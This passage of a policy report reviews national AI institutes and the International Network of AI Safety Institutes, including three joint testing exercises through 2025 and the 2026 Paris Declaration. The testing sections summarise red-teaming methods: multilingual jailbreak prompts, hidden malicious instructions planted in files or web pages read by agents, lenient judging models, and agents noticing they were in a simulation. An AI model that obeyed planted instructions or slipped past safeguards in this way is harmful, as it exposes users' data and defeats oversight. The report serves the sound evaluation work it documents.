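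The American institute still publishes some of its work. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how far AI improves people's ability to do a task. Other institutes can use guidance like this to make their methods more compatible with the American ones, but it contains no information about the risks of a particular model.

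In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the centre harder to abolish, though it would not by itself stop an administration from changing the centre's priorities.

### Australia, France, Germany and Italy

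Three of the four signatories without an institute have since created one or decided to.

France was the first to act, setting up an AI Evaluation Center in 2024 under Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national testing laboratory. Araujo and colleagues thought it might start a second wave of institutes concerned with innovation as well as safety. In January 2025 the government brought Inria, LNE, its cybersecurity agency and a unit that studies digital platforms into a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA. The institute was mostly a way to coordinate existing teams, not a new organisation.

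Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding, and planned to open it in early 2026. Wählisch's list from September 2026 includes it.

Germany's National Security Council did not agree to create an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI) until June 2026. The institute will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. Wählisch links the wider public interest in the plan to a debate over whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against the German financial system.

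In September, Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were still competing to host the German institute, and its scope was also undecided. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wanted a research body focused on threats to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. Wählisch considers it more important to settle which authority can demand action once the institute has found a serious risk. Germany is better placed to do this than the UK was in 2023, because the AI Office can already act against companies under EU law.

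Italy still has no institute, and Wählisch does not list one. A September 2025 law made two existing agencies, one for digital government and one for cybersecurity, responsible for supervising AI. The Italian government may see less need for a testing body of its own because the AI Office deals with the most advanced models for the whole EU, but France and Germany are in the same position and chose differently.

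## What the signatories did together afterwards

Representatives of ten institutes and government offices met in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement, the Network described its work as "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). CSIS calls the Seoul Statement the Network's "founding document".

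### Ten members, nine of them signatories

Nine of the eleven signatories became members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, the Republic of Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. Kenya, which had not signed the statement, became the tenth member. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, take part only through the EU. CSIS regarded both as potential members until the US government named Kenya instead.

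The two countries were probably left out more because the EU AI Office already covered them than because they had no institute. Australia had no institute either and still got a seat, and the Network admits "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. The EU AI Office also covered France, but France had a new evaluation centre to contribute. Kenya gave the Network its only African member, which suited the members' plan to involve countries "at all levels of development". The membership was still the same in July 2026, a month after Germany decided to create an institute.

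### What the launch produced

The members chose four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of other countries. They did not include incident monitoring or research security, which are both in the Seoul Statement. Each of the four plans contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", qualifiers the leaders had also used. The American institute became the first chair, which answered one of CSIS's questions about leadership.

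The Seoul Statement had not mentioned funding, but at the launch governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, according to NIST's fact sheet (2024). Synthetic content is AI-generated material that people can use for fraud, impersonation or sexual abuse. The United States designated $3.8 million through its aid agency. Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia A$2.2 million (US$1.42 million) a year. Two foundations and a fund supported by AI companies and philanthropies added $4.25 million.

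These sums total about $11.3 million with one year of the Korean and Australian money, and $16.7 million with all four years of the Korean money. However, the American money was for several kinds of AI work in developing countries, including work on synthetic content. NIST listed no pledges from the other seven members. Australia and Canada led the Network's research agenda on AI-generated content, which was published in July 2025.

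The members also agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including transparency and reproducibility. Few people would disagree with the list, but the members did not decide how to apply it, leaving that for later discussions.

### Three joint testing exercises

The Seoul leaders listed exchanging evaluations and creating them jointly among the things cooperation "may include". Of the activities on that list, members have done this one most visibly, through three joint testing exercises. In each, several institutes tested the same AI models together, mainly to compare and improve their methods.

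| Date | Lead institutes | Models | Languages | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in the language tests | 10 | Safeguards in different languages; cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two unnamed models, in the fraud and leakage tests | 9 | Agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity |

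The November 2024 exercise was a pilot on an open model from Meta. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that American, British and Singaporean testers gave the model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers and the US 96.4%. The teams compared their code and logs, and traced the differences to limits on output length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's working. A model that is cut off before it reaches its answer gets no credit, even if it was on its way to the right one. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

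The reading test produced a different kind of gap. The American testers measured a score of 82.7 and the British 73.3, after the Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining their instructions. Neither score is a mistake, since the American one is closer to what the model could do with help and the British one to what it did with basic instructions. A government that received only the two numbers could not have known this, so the pilot showed in a small way why the Seoul leaders wanted interoperable methods. It showed much less about the model, because two of the three tests were probably too easy, as the testers knew.

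For the February 2025 exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English unexpectedly did worse than several other languages.

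The members also tested whether a third AI model could replace the human reviewers, and found that it could not do so reliably. Its ratings differed from the reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, it had marked an answer as acceptable when the answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

Literal translation was another weakness. One prompt depended on the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request the Canadian reviewers saw was no longer improper under their law.

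The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The fraud and leakage tests had 156 tasks in each language. In some, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the request was so vague that an agent might send private data to the wrong person. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller.

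Those low pass rates reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use its tools. Execution failures affected about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Each result came from a single run. All three exercises used models available by mid-2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the far more capable agents of late 2026.

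The lessons about method should stay useful for longer. Two judging models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually too lenient. Some agents' outputs mentioned being in a simulation, so the testers recommended more realistic tools. They also found that institutes need to agree in advance on which tasks are malicious, for example whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The members had already improved on the previous exercise by using a second judging model and keeping the models' verdicts off the reviewers' main worksheets.

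### Who ran the tests

All ten members contributed to at least one exercise, but their roles were very unequal. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each member's documented roles from the published reports. The report on the pilot identifies only the three lead institutes, so the other members could have at most two documented roles.

| Member | Exercises with a documented role | Exercises led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
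|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Republic of Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either, so money doesn't fully explain the difference. Adan and colleagues add that the reports may leave out some of the smaller partners' work, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles.

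Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. This would make results harder to compare than if one institute ran everything on one platform. But the Seoul leaders also wanted the institutes to strengthen each other's capacity for testing, and an institute learns less about testing if it never runs a model. The judging models were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where a stronger role for native speakers might have helped.

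The American role shrank quickly. The US institute helped lead the pilot, only commented on the cybersecurity analysis in February 2025, and was absent from the July exercise. The United States was still in the Network, however, and the Australian Department of Industry lists it among those at the Network's Vancouver meeting that same month. Kenya is the only member missing from the list. Araujo and colleagues had expected the UK and the US to develop tests for others, including Japan, to use. In practice, Singapore took over much of the American role, and Japan helped lead an exercise itself.

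Adan and colleagues found no joint testing exercise published between July 2025 and October 2026, a long gap in a field where models change every few months.

### A new name and the first guidance

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's "evolving priorities" and to the need for evaluation science to keep pace with the technology. Although these reasons explain the addition of "measurement", they don't explain why the members removed "safety".

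MLex, a regulatory news service, noted the omission in the headline of its notice, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The Network may have changed its name simply because the old one no longer described two of its leading members. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year.

A more sceptical reading is that the members could no longer agree on safety as a common purpose and kept only the technical part. The San Diego discussions offer some support for this. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, members and companies did not settle whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm, which is an odd question for safety institutes to leave open. Still, the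 joint exercises had been mainly about method from the start, and the pilot had used school mathematics. The new name describes the members' joint work better than the old one did, though it also lowers expectations of what they might do next.

The members agreed on eight general principles in San Diego, including that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, report enough detail for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures.

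They turned some of this into their first best-practice guidance, completed around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models built by other organisations. It covers choosing benchmarks and the settings for running a model, scoring answers, drawing out a model's full abilities, and debugging. Much of this would have helped the three teams whose mathematics scores differed in 2024. The members plan to cover agents next.

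### The remaining clauses

Although evaluators don't have to follow it, the guidance is also the clearest progress on the leaders' intention to coordinate on standards. It complements an American document, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States still influences the common methods even though it did not join the last joint exercise.

Progress on sharing information about particular models is harder to judge. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't say which did worse, and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs, so an outside reader can't use either report to avoid a weak model. Institutes may well warn each other privately, but there would be no public record of those warnings.

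In February 2026 the members still regarded the question of what evaluators should share as open. The Canadian CAISI later proposed that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as working jailbreaks and test data on chemical or biological weapons. This proposal, which UK AISI also described, would serve the leaders' aim of research security too, but the Network has not adopted it as a rule.

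The signatories intended shared scientific assessments to guide policy, but it may be impossible for outsiders to check whether they do. A government can endorse the International AI Safety Report and ignore it, or rely on it without citing it.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of leaders, researchers and AI executives, many of whom joined by video. The Dutch government published the resulting declaration as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible", but they give the Network no money, deadline or specific task. They also credit several earlier initiatives, including the companies' safety commitments from the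 Seoul summit, but do not mention the Seoul Statement.

Some of the other promises are firmer than anything the Seoul leaders wrote about sharing results. The Paris signatories "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository for them. They are more tentative about incidents, seeing value in classifying them the same way and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This suggests that the governments still had no satisfactory joint system for monitoring incidents two and a half years after the Seoul leaders had raised the idea.

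In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, although the companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to be able to shut down their models. Google and Meta did not sign.

Only four of the eleven Seoul signatories (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) are on the Dutch government's list of 10 November. The other seven are Australia, the European Union, Germany, Italy, the Republic of Korea, Singapore and the United States. Some of them may have been slow to endorse the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has an earlier list without the UK or Japan, and notes that the declaration was still open to new endorsements.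 The American absence looks more deliberate, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.
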